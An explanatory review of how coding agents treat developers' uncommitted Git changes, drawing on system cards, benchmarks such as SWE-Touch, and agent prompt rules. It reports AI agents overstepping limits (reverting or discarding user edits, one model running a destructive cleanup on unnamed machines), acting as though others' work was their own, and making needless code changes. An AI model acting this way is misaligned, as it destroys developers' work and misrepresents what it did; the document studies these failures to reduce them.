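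In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether an inferred purpose is useful, but do not score whether it is correct. Their system writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on a proposed change, to try to expose bugs. One version treats every change as if it were a bug. The other infers the change's intent from its code, title and summary, lists ways an attempt to carry out that intent could go wrong, and writes tests for those. The first version produced at least one such test for 4.0 percent of changes, and the second did so for 7.9 percent.

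That is a substantial improvement, but the second version adds both the intent and the list of risks, so the gain may not come from intent alone. A failing test also doesn't necessarily indicate a bug. The researchers contacted engineers about 41 of the failures, and the engineers confirmed eight as real problems, four of them serious. This suggests that even after screening, when the code's behavior doesn't match a model's interpretation of its purpose, the interpretation is often wrong.

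*Atomizer* describes a system for separating changes that belong to different tasks. On an existing set of 1,612 C# test commits, each combining two or three real commits, the system assigned 57.0 percent of changed statements to the right group, compared with 50.5 percent for the best earlier method. On a small set annotated by expert developers, it reached 61.6 percent for C# and 64.7 percent for Java. Accuracy barely changed when Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

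Even so, a system built for this task put roughly four in ten changed statements in the wrong group. An agent that separates the export from the login bug by reading the diff should treat its division as a guess. Two of the system's steps are worth copying. The first extracts each change with only the surrounding code needed to understand it, and accuracy fell to 48.1 percent without it. The second checks each group for changes that don't belong, and removing it lowered accuracy to 51.2 percent.

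All of these studies use changes that developers or their assistants had submitted for review or committed, not half-finished work. A submitted change usually has a title and contains all its parts, and its author has had a chance to remove the debug prints. An agent reading a working tree would therefore probably score lower. However, the agent can see which parts the developer staged first, which a commit doesn't show, and notes like those in `notes.txt`, which rarely get committed.

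Research on predicting a developer's next edit comes closer to studying work in progress. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) presents TRACE, a system that suggests further edits across a whole project, using a language model for some and ordinary programming tools for others. In simulated editing based on real commits, its suggestions had an acceptance rate of 27.71 percent, similar to Cursor's. A new way of representing edits improved its prediction of where to edit by 14.57 percent and of what to write by 7.40 percent. How earlier changes are represented to an agent therefore seems to matter, as well as their content.

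These results don't show how much the recent edits improve the predictions. Chen and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, gave their models earlier edits along with the code, but a model might guess many next edits from the surrounding code alone, for example when the code defines a function that nothing calls yet. To measure the effect of the recent edits, researchers have to run the same model on the same cases with and without them. For a coding agent, the equivalent comparison would be how often it picks the right task when given the same requests with and without the uncommitted changes.

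Intermediate edits can also mislead. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), based on 53,600 developer edits, asks models to predict the final form of code that a developer has inserted. The prompt can include versions from partway through the editing, with a warning that code deleted in one of them may still appear in the final version. Developers cut code to move it, or remove it briefly to see what breaks. An agent that reads the working tree during such a test will see a deletion that the developer didn't mean to keep.

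## Telling the developer's changes from the agent's own

So far, every uncommitted change in the example has been the developer's, but after the agent's first edit, the working tree contains changes from both. If the agent mistakes the developer's code for its own, it may delete the only copy while tidying up. It may also mistake its own earlier guess for the developer's code and treat it as evidence of what the developer wants.

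Developers often change files during a session with a coding agent. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found repository changes attributed to the user in 59.0 percent of the sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents. The figure covers changes of every kind, so it doesn't show how often the user and the agent worked on the same lines.

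### Git records no author for uncommitted work

Git records an author for each commit, but not for changes in the working tree or the index. `git blame`, which prints the author of each line in a file, labels uncommitted lines "Not Committed Yet" whoever wrote them. File ownership usually doesn't distinguish the developer's changes from the agent's either, because an agent on the developer's machine usually runs under the developer's account.

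Even a commit may not show whether the developer or the agent made it. Git takes the author's name from its configuration, so an agent's commits look like the developer's unless the harness sets a different name or adds a note to the message. The same is true of stash entries, which are also commits.

If a file was last modified before the session started, the agent probably hasn't edited it in this session, but a later modification time doesn't show who made the change.

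Suppose the developer left the error branch in `src/api.py` half-written, and the agent finishes it. Before the session, `git diff` showed the developer's lines as one hunk. Now it shows one longer hunk, without distinguishing the developer's lines from the ones the agent added below them.

### How an agent loses track of its edits

At first, the agent can look back at its own commands because they are still in its context window, the text a model can take in at once. Long sessions outgrow that window. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests of one of the company's coding models, describes a process called compaction that lets the model work across several context windows, over millions of tokens in a single task. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter one, which loses some detail. A summary such as "finished error handling in `src/api.py`" records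 the file and the purpose but not which lines were there before the agent's edits.

A new session starts with no history. If the developer closes the agent mid-task and returns the next morning, the agent's edits are still in the working tree and look like any other uncommitted changes. Suppose yesterday's agent guessed that a failed export should return status code 500. Today's agent finds the number in the code and may take it for the developer's decision. In the Cursor case that KamilTheDev described, a model in a new chat similarly mistook another model's feature for the user's work.

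When two agents work in the same directory, each sees the other's edits as changes it didn't make and can't tell from the files whether the developer made them. If each agent has its own linked worktree, the agents at least don't write to the same copies of the files.

### Comparing a snapshot with an edit log

A harness can keep the record that Git doesn't. It needs a copy of the files from the start of the session and a log of every edit the agent makes. If it applies the logged edits to the starting copy, it gets the files as they would be if only the agent had touched them. Comparing the versions then sorts the changes by origin:

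| From | To | The difference contains |
|---|---|---|
| HEAD | starting copy | uncommitted work from before the session |
| starting copy | copy with the agent's edits applied | the agent's edits |
| copy with the agent's edits applied | file on disk | everything else since the session began |

The starting copy has to include file contents, so a status block like Claude Code's isn't enough.

Suppose the developer's error branch looked like this at the start:

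```python
except ExportError:
    pass
```

The agent replaces `pass` with `return json_error("Export failed")`. Meanwhile, the developer deletes the debug print in `src/auth.py`. The log has no edit to `src/auth.py`, so the copy of that file with the agent's edits matches the starting copy. The missing print shows up only in the last comparison. The agent can conclude that it didn't delete the print and shouldn't put it back.

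An agent can use the same versions to undo only its own work. `git merge-file` takes a current file, a base version and a third version, and applies the changes from the base to the third version to the current file. If the current file is the one on disk, the base is the copy with the agent's edits and the third version is the starting copy, the command removes the agent's edits and keeps the developer's. It is safest to run it with `-p`, which prints the result without changing the file.

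This works when the developer and the agent edited different parts of a file, but not when they edited the same lines. Suppose the developer rewrites the agent's message, so the line reads `return json_error("Could not create the CSV file")`. The developer chose the words and the agent wrote the rest. Restoring `pass` would delete the developer's wording, and leaving the line would keep part of the agent's edit. `git merge-file` reports a conflict here, which is correct because what the developer would want can't be determined from the log. The agent can leave the line alone or ask the developer.

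The log can also be incomplete. If it covers only the harness's editing tool, it misses changes the agent makes with shell commands, for example by running a formatter or a package manager, and the comparison attributes them to the developer. That error is fairly safe, because the agent will leave some of its own changes in place. The harness could instead compare the files before and after each command, but then anything the developer saves during a two-minute test run would count as the agent's, and the agent might delete it.

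Moved code is harder to handle. If the agent moves the developer's error branch into a new file, `src/errors.py`, the log correctly shows that the agent created the file, but the developer wrote the code in it. An agent that later cleans up the files it created would delete the developer's work.

The developer can also adopt the agent's code. If they read the finished error branch and stage it, they have chosen those lines for the next commit, even though the log still lists them as the agent's. A record of who typed each line is therefore not enough to establish whose work it is.

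### OpenAI's training with a simulated user

OpenAI reports that, during training, its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they encountered user edits in the middle of a task. It doesn't say how much more likely, or why. One plausible reason is that a model treats code it didn't write as damage and restores the file to a version it has already read. OpenAI also warns that short instructions such as "reset the branch" can hide commands like `git reset --hard`.

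To correct this, OpenAI changed the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the coding model worked. The coding model received a reward if it did not revert those edits during the task. OpenAI then tested how well its models preserve user changes and avoid destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex scored 0.70, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model with the new training, scored 0.75.

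OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) report the same finding and the same training for the next two coding models. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the company also added prompting to Codex CLI so that the model would clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced two harder measures, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) repeated them:

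| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The two new measures come closest to testing whether a model can tell its own changes from the user's. OpenAI trained its agents to revert their own changes after long stretches of work while protecting simulated user work in the same files or folders, and tested them on difficult examples. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions, but only 0.01 for perfect reversion and 0.08 for preserving the user's work. These skills differ because a model can avoid overwriting other people's code during an ordinary task by keeping away from it, but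 to undo its own work it has to know which changes are its own.

OpenAI doesn't define perfect reversion precisely. If it means that the model removed all its own work and left the user's intact, and if the scores are shares of test cases, GPT-5.5 improved mainly at removing its own changes. GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved the user's work in 53 percent of cases but reverted perfectly in only 18 percent, so in most of the cases where it preserved the user's work, it left some of its own changes behind. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 57 percent of cases and reverted perfectly in nearly all of those. In the other 43 percent, its cleanup would still have damaged some of the user's work.

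GPT-5.5 had the best reversion scores, but its card also reports a test in which it acted as though existing work was its own significantly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did. OpenAI took the beginnings of coding sessions recorded inside the company and had both models continue them, with simulated responses from outside tools. Nearly all the misbehavior in the test was of low severity. OpenAI doesn't describe the cases involving existing work, which could range from taking credit for code to rewriting it.

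### Avoiding damage and finishing the task

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) changed the measure again. The test puts user changes and data into the working environment in ways designed to get in the model's way. It reports how often the model avoids overwriting them, and how often it avoids overwriting them and also completes the task:

| Model | Avoidance only | Avoidance and correctness |
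|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the smallest. A model that changes nothing would avoid every overwrite, so a high avoidance score doesn't show that a model is useful. Sol left the user's changes alone in 83 percent of cases, but it both left them alone and finished the task correctly in only 44 percent. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so the scores aren't estimates of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

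According to the card, OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to make them careful about overwriting. The earlier scores therefore reflect both the model and its instructions, and part of the jump from 0.76 to 0.88 may come from the prompting that OpenAI added with GPT-5.3-Codex. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to train this caution into the model. Sol scores slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoidance, which is less of a step backward if Sol had less prompting, but OpenAI doesn't report a test of the two models with identical prompts. It also doesn't give scores for perfect reversion or preserved user work alongside these, so the series that best measured attribution stops at GPT-5.5.

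OpenAI tested whether a second model could detect destructive handling of user changes from the agent's written reasoning alone. Detection was better for Sol than for GPT-5.5 because Sol wrote out its planned deletions and reversions more explicitly. OpenAI notes that better detection doesn't necessarily mean the behavior was more common. The company's internal monitoring also caught Sol running a destructive cleanup on three virtual machines the user hadn't named. Sol then acknowledged that uncommitted work may have been lost.

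OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in tests of browsing and professional computer use. Both results are encouraging, but they combine many kinds of misbehavior, so they don't show how much better Astra is at recognizing a developer's edits.

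OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases behind the user-edit scores, so readers can't judge whether the drop from 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.86 for GPT-5.4 Thinking is more than noise. It doesn't explain what counts as destructive, for example whether stashing the user's changes fails the test. It also doesn't say whether the simulated user's conflicting edits contradicted the task or only changed lines the agent was also editing.

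Anthropic has taken a different approach in its system cards since Claude Mythos Preview. Its test resumes real Claude Code sessions just before a destructive act, which makes it more realistic than a test with invented edits. But because something was about to go wrong in each of these sessions, the failure rate on them would be higher than the rate across all sessions.

### What happens when the developer's edit is wrong

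OpenAI rewards a model for leaving the user's changes in place. Tan and colleagues examined a case where doing so makes the agent fail. Their benchmark, SWE-Touch, takes existing programming tasks and adds edits by a simulated user who has misunderstood the code. They cite related work on agents whose view of a repository is out of date, such as *SyncMind* (2025), but they found no earlier coding benchmark in which the user changes the code during the task.

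The main experiment uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests that check whether a repair works. For each task, three models attempted a repair, and the researchers used the overlap between the attempts to find the lines that mattered. A separate agent based on GPT 5.5 then wrote a small, plausible edit near those lines, averaging seven changed lines. The researchers checked that the edit didn't solve the task, and that the known correct repair worked without the edit but failed with it in place. They found a suitable edit for 192 tasks. In the other eight, the agent being tested received only messages.

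When the agent under test read or changed the relevant code, the benchmark applied the edit and sent a message from the simulated user. It could do this up to three times in a run, with the same edit each time. Nine models attempted every task three times with the edits and three times without:

| Model | Solved without edits (%) | Solved with edits (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
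| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

The average loss was 7.7 points. The two models that did best without the edits also lost the least, but for the other models, performance without the edits was a poor predictor of how much they lost. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third without the edits and eighth with them. GPT 5.5's small loss may be misleading, since an agent based on the same model wrote the edits and may have made mistakes that GPT 5.5 is good at spotting.

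The researchers also tried 25 longer tasks from each of two other benchmarks, with a different edit at each of three points in the work. The average loss was 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. Claude Opus 4.8 lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 points on DeepSWE, but with 25 tasks and two runs each, 10 points is only five runs. Several models solved almost nothing on DeepSWE even when they worked alone, so their scores could not fall much.

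To test whether any outside change throws an agent off, the researchers gave seven of the models a harmless edit instead, a small step toward the correct repair. Their average success rate changed by 0.1 point, compared with a drop of 7.2 points with the wrong edits. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the helpful edit arrived only once, after the agent had already worked on that code, and its usefulness may have offset some disruption. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the main difficulty was the wrong code rather than the interruption.

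### Silent edits and insistent users

Developers don't usually announce every edit, so one variation is especially relevant to a coding agent. The researchers applied the wrong edits silently, and separately sent the messages without any edits. Each number is the change in points from the same model working alone:

| Model | Message only | Silent edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
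| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |

These results come from single runs of 200 tasks, so each task is worth half a percentage point, and most of the differences are small. The loss for MiniMax M2.7 is too large to dismiss, and it came mostly from the code. Telling the models about the edit didn't reliably help. But the messages came from a simulated user who was confident that the edit was right, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neutral list of changed lines would help an agent notice them.

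The researchers then examined 526 runs in which the edits were present and a model failed a task it had solved without them. In 63.3 percent, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9 percent, the agent had replaced it with something else that was also wrong, and in 11.6 percent it had corrected only part of the problem. GPT 5.5 classified the runs without being told which model had produced each one. Two independent passes agreed on the main cause in 93.9 percent of cases, so the labels are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

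MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the conflicting code in more than 70 percent of their failures. Claude Opus 4.8 kept it in only 17.2 percent, and more often replaced it with a faulty repair of its own. Models that challenged the edit more often tended to lose less, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across the nine models. A more capable model may be better at both noticing and fixing mistakes, so the correlation doesn't prove that challenging an edit improves the result.

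Successful runs didn't typically involve more testing than failed ones. In a sample of 90 runs, the agent acted against the user's last edit in 64, and 18 of those still failed. Among the 64, successful and failed runs both had a median of one test command after the edit. Tan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on whether the tests cover the affected behavior.

Agents may have kept some of the code because they were obeying the user, not because they failed to notice the edit. The researchers instructed the simulated user to become firmer with each message and, by the third, to insist that the agent stop reverting or rewriting the implementation. If the agent had removed the edit, the benchmark tried to restore it. An agent in a real repository would have good reason to comply if its developer restored the same code and demanded that it stay, but SWE-Touch counts complying as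 a failure if the tests fail. Obedience can't be the full explanation, though, because scores also fell when the edits were silent and no user insisted on keeping them.

### Keeping an edit without trusting it

OpenAI's training rewards a model for not reverting the user's edits, and the SWE-Touch benchmark rewards it for getting past edits that are wrong. These goals don't necessarily conflict, because an agent can preserve a change without believing that it is correct. OpenAI's test checks whether the developer's work survives, while SWE-Touch runs the program's tests and never checks whether the developer could get the edit back.

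Suppose the developer edits `src/api.py` during the session so that failed exports return plain text, while the new test expects JSON. The agent could respond in several ways:

| Response | Developer's version survives | Program passes its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the edit as it is | yes | no |
| Discard all unstaged changes to the file and rewrite the branch | no | yes, if the new code is right |
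| Leave the edit and report the conflict | yes | no, until the developer decides |
| Save a copy, correct only the conflicting lines and tell the developer | yes, in the copy | yes, if the correction is right |

SWE-Touch can't distinguish a response that discards the developer's work from one that saves it first. Tan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer, typically reverted the edit with `git checkout` or `git stash` and then rewrote the code. In the benchmark, the file held only the simulated user's mistake and the agent's own work. In the example, a `git checkout` of `src/api.py` would also remove the rest of the half-written error branch. A `git stash` would keep a copy, but this would help only if someone remembered it was there.

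OpenAI's avoidance score has the opposite weakness, because a model can score well by building on an edit that is plainly wrong. The combined score in the GPT-5.6 card is better, since the agent has to preserve the user's changes and complete the task. It would be more informative if OpenAI disclosed whether any of those changes conflicted with a correct solution.

There is some evidence that a model trained to protect user edits can still challenge a bad one. GPT 5.5 scored about 0.9 on OpenAI's avoidance measure and lost the least in SWE-Touch, where it removed or replaced the user's last edit in nine of ten sampled runs. However, ten runs is a small sample, and some of those replacements might have counted as destructive in OpenAI's test.

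The agent in the example has a harder problem than the models in SWE-Touch, where the researchers had checked in advance that the user was wrong. When the developer changes the error to plain text but a test still requires JSON, the edit may be a mistake, or the developer may have changed their mind and not updated the test yet. `notes.txt` is evidence for JSON, but the edit is newer than the note. Knowing that the developer made the change rules out an accidental edit by the agent, but the agent still has to ask which version the developer now wants.

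## What an agent may do with changes it finds

Uncommitted changes are evidence of what the developer is doing, but they don't establish that the developer wants the agent to continue the work or that the agent may alter or discard any of it. This is true even when the agent knows who made a change and what it is for.

In the CSV export example, the route, the failing test and the notes are strong evidence that the developer is building an export that reports errors as JSON. If the developer asks only what the `/reports` route returns, the agent should answer the question and leave the error branch alone. The developer may want to write it themselves, or may be waiting for a colleague to settle the format.

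An agent asked to continue the work may alter some of it, since it can't finish the error branch without replacing `pass`. The request doesn't permit it to delete `notes.txt`, even if the finished feature makes the notes obsolete.

An agent also needs permission to delete work that the developer seems to have abandoned. People keep abandoned code so that they can return to it or copy from it. If the export files are three weeks old and the developer is busy with the login bug, the agent may be right that nobody is working on the export, but the developer may still want the files.

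### The argument for leaving changes alone

The argument for preserving a change that the agent finds has four premises:

1. The agent didn't make the change.
2. No request from the developer covers discarding it.
3. Discarding it may destroy the only copy.
4. Leaving it in place, or asking, costs less than the likely loss.

If all four hold, the agent should leave the change or ask about it. In practice, any of them can fail.

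The agent may have lost track of whether it made the change. If it can't show that the change is its own, the argument still applies, even without proof that the developer wrote the code. Output that a command can regenerate, such as a coverage report, is an exception because it hardly matters who produced it.

A request may also cover more or less than it seems to. Suppose the developer has made two bad commits and types "reset the branch". `git reset --hard HEAD~2` removes both commits from the branch, but also discards all staged and unstaged changes to tracked files. The developer clearly wants the commits gone but may have forgotten about the half-written error-handling code. `git reset --keep HEAD~2` removes the commits and leaves the uncommitted edits on disk, though it unstages any that were staged. If the bad commits also changed one of the edited files, Git aborts the command, and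 the agent then has a good reason to ask.

Another copy of the changes may exist, for example in a stash entry or a checkpoint saved by the harness. The agent has to confirm that the copy contains the version now on disk, because a checkpoint saved before the developer's last edit will be missing that edit. Even a perfect copy only reduces the harm of discarding the original and doesn't give the agent permission to do it.

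### The cost of asking

The strongest objection to this caution is that a developer gains very little from delegating a task if they return an hour later to find a question about a debug print. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For long tasks, the guide suggests prompts that encourage the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and carry on.

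A simple calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. Suppose a change is in the agent's way. Let p be the probability that the developer still wants it, L the time it would take to replace, and c the time lost by asking. The agent should ask if:

```
p × L > c
```

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer still wants some uncommitted code that an agent is about to delete. If the code took an hour to write, the expected loss is six minutes. Asking the developer takes three minutes, so the agent should ask. If the agent first saves a copy that the developer could restore in two minutes, the expected loss falls to 12 seconds, and it makes more sense to delete the code and report what happened. But if the developer has gone home, an answer could take all night, and it would be absurd to ask about every small doubt.

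Most changes don't interfere with the agent's task. The debug print in `src/auth.py` doesn't stop the agent from finishing the export, so the agent can leave it there without asking.

An agent can also keep working after it asks a question. An OpenAI guide describes an optional tool that lets the model ask the user something and meanwhile continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. The same guide still has the model stop before destructive or irreversible actions, so it supports asking fewer questions about how to write the error branch, but not skipping the question of whether to delete it.

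An agent also has to be able to undo its own mistakes. If it could never revert anything, every failed attempt would stay in the working tree for the developer to clean up. A workable rule therefore has to let the agent remove changes that it can show are its own.

### Five requests in the example repository

The working tree in the example still contains the staged route and CSV function, the unstaged error branch and debug print, and the untracked test file and notes. What the agent may do with them depends on the request.

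If the developer's first message is "Commit this," the agent should run a plain `git commit`, because the developer has already chosen what to include by staging it. Running `git add -A` first would add the debug print, the notes and half an error branch. The case for including the test file is stronger, but one of its tests fails, so the agent should leave it out and mention that it is still untracked. If the agent has just finished the error branch when the developer makes the request, "this" probably includes that work too, so the agent should stage those lines before committing.

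*Agent rules for git* (steipete, 2025), a developer's published instructions for his own agents, suits several agents that each work on whole files, but not a developer who stages by hunk. Each agent may commit only the files it touched and must name each path in the command, which keeps agents from committing each other's files. But when `git commit` receives a path, it records the whole file from the working tree, so naming `src/api.py` would commit the unfinished error branch along with the route. For new files, the rules begin with `git restore --staged :/`, which unstages everything in the repository and so erases the developer's selection of what to commit.

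If the developer asks the agent to "get the tests passing," the agent may finish the error branch and correct the route if it turns out to be faulty. It should leave the route correction unstaged, so that the index still holds the developer's version and `git diff` shows how the new version differs. The debug print and the notes don't affect the tests, so the agent has no reason to touch them.

"Clean up the repo" could mean deleting build output, removing debug prints, formatting the code or getting `git status` to print nothing. OpenAI's warning about short instructions also covers "clean the folder", which can result in `git clean -xfd`. Here, that command would delete the new test file, the notes and any ignored file with the developer's local settings. The agent can use `git clean -ndx` to list what Git would remove without removing it. It can then delete output that it knows how to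 regenerate and list the rest for the developer.

Agents sometimes discard changes without being asked to clean up. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that Codex CLI treats files changed during its session as something to clean up and restores them to the previous commit.

If the developer says "Undo what you did," the agent should reverse only its own edits, using its log. Running `git checkout` on `src/api.py` would also remove the developer's half of the error branch. The agent also has to undo any staging it did, which is difficult if its `git add` replaced a version the developer had staged. If the agent has lost its log, it should list the changes it believes it made and let the developer confirm them.

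**"Look at the login bug on main."** The developer is asking about another branch. `git switch main` would carry the export changes over to `main`, or fail if they conflict with the files there. Stashing them first would move the developer's work just for the agent's convenience. The agent can read the committed file with `git show main:src/auth.py`. If it needs to run the code, it can create a linked worktree with `git worktree add ../login-check main` and leave the developer's directory as it is.

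The new directory won't contain the debug print, which may be the best clue to where the developer was looking, so the agent should read it in the original directory. The new directory also won't contain ignored files such as local settings, and their absence alone may make tests fail. Because "look at" is a weaker instruction than "fix", a sensible agent would report the cause and propose a repair before changing anything on `main`.

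### The rules in the agents' instructions

A harness usually gives the model rules about changes like these. OpenAI (2025) published such rules for GPT-5-Codex in September, and they begin with a warning that the model may be in a dirty working tree. Tech Dev Notes' *prompts/gpt_5_codex_prompt.md* contains a full copy from a later Codex CLI release, 0.148.0-alpha.5. *feat*, a commit to the Codex code, added the rule against amending commits, which would alter work already in the history.

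The instructions for GPT-5.5 are different. They appear in *lha 1.0.2*, a published fork of Codex that changes the agent's name.

| Situation | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent didn't make | Never revert them unless the user asks | The same |
| Unexpected changes during the work | Stop at once and ask the user | Leave them and work with them; ask only if they make the task impossible |
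| `git reset --hard` and `git checkout --` | Only if the user requests or approves them | Only if the user has clearly asked; if the request is ambiguous, get approval |
| Amending a commit | Only if the user asks | No rule in the section on editing |

Both versions of the rule protect the developer's work, but the older one interrupts far more often because the agent must stop at every unexpected change. Users had changed files in most of the sessions that Tan and colleagues examined, and a formatter's changes would also make the agent stop. The newer rule avoids these interruptions by having the agent assume that an unexpected change came from the user or from generated output.

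The newer rule carries a different risk, which is that an agent told to work with a user's edits may more readily build on a mistaken one. Agents in SWE-Touch often failed this way. Suppose again that the developer changes the export error to plain text while the test expects JSON. Under the GPT-5-Codex rules, the agent stops as soon as it notices the edit. Under the GPT-5.5 rules, an agent told to "get the tests passing" should still ask the developer, because it can't satisfy both the edit and the test. But an agent told to add a progress bar would carry on and might never mention the conflict. It would do better to finish the task and mention the conflict in its final message.

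The cloud version of Codex had nearly the opposite rule in 2025. *System Prompt of Codex*, an unofficial copy of its instructions, tells the agent to commit its changes and leave the working tree clean, and adds that "only committed code will be evaluated". *Codex system prompt*, another copy dated September 2025, has the same lines.

The rule is fairly safe in a cloud session, which, according to OpenAI's *Prompting*, works in its own clone after the developer has pushed the code to GitHub. The developer's uncommitted changes never reach the clone, so the agent can't lose them or learn from them. A cloud agent asked to get the tests passing wouldn't find the uncommitted route, error branch or export tests, and might report that all the tests already pass.

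A rule to leave a clean tree would be dangerous on the developer's own machine, because the agent could satisfy it only by committing, stashing or deleting the debug print and the notes. steipete's rules make a similar distinction by lifting the ban on destructive commands in Codex Web and Cursor. This makes sense for Codex Web, which works in a clone, but much less sense for a Cursor session that edits the developer's own files.

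The wording of these rules may spread beyond Codex, because OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends its standard Codex-Max prompt as the starting point for other harnesses. But a rule in a prompt only influences the model, whereas a technical block in the harness can prevent a command from running.

### When the change already contains the fix

A developer may ask for a fix that the code no longer needs. Suppose the developer reports that exports crash on an empty table, but the unstaged changes in a partly staged file already contain a correct fix. The agent should run the code, confirm that it works and explain that the fix is already there but uncommitted.

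Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested how agents handle reports of bugs that no longer exist (*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, 2026). They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied and committed the correct fix, and then gave the agent the original report. The agent succeeded if it left the executable code alone, though it could add tests or edit comments. Five models, running in harnesses that included Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, made needless changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

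The wording of the request made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the codebase to address the report | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5 | 88.5 |

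The last two rows differ mainly in whether the agent has explicit permission to do nothing. Sonnet 4.6 recognized that the bug was already fixed about equally often under both instructions, in 79.5 and 81.0 percent of runs, but when told only to reproduce and fix the bug, it often changed the code anyway. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason raised its score from 61.5 to 65.8 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference.

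Uncommitted fixes may be harder to notice than committed ones, because an agent that checks only the Git history will miss them. In the runs with the plain bug report, the last commit contained the fix. Sonnet 4.6 had checked the history in 63.8 percent of the runs where it left the code alone, but in only 31.4 percent of the runs where it made needless edits. Tests help as well. When the repository already contained a correct test for the bug, the two models left the code alone in 72.7 and 70.0 percent of cases.

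Agents were more likely to wrongly leave the code alone after a failed fix if they had the option to report that the bug was gone. Gloaguen and colleagues applied a failed repair by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, in 150 tasks, so the agent still had to change the code. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 70.7 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3 percent. With the option to report that the bug was gone, these rates rose to 81.3 and 93.6 percent.

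The failed repair also made the tasks much harder. Given only the bug report, the models solved 8.7 and 5.3 percent of them, compared with 27.3 and 24.4 percent of the same tasks without the failed repair. All these rates are low partly because the researchers chose tasks that GPT-5 nano had failed. This part of the study most resembles finding half-finished work, and it suggests that agents too readily accept an existing attempt as complete. In the export example, the test for failed exports still fails, which gives the agent a good safeguard against this mistake.

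### Whether agents ask

If the agent can't tell from the code or the request what the developer wants, it has to ask or guess. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested agents on a version of SWE-bench Verified with important details missing from the tasks. Their system separated noticing missing information from writing the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 69.40 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.20 percent for a standard single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones, which is some evidence that an agent that asks questions won't ask them constantly.

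Separating the two jobs seems sensible, because an agent writing code may fill a gap in its instructions without noticing it. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which also uses issues from SWE-bench Verified, found that models have trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones.

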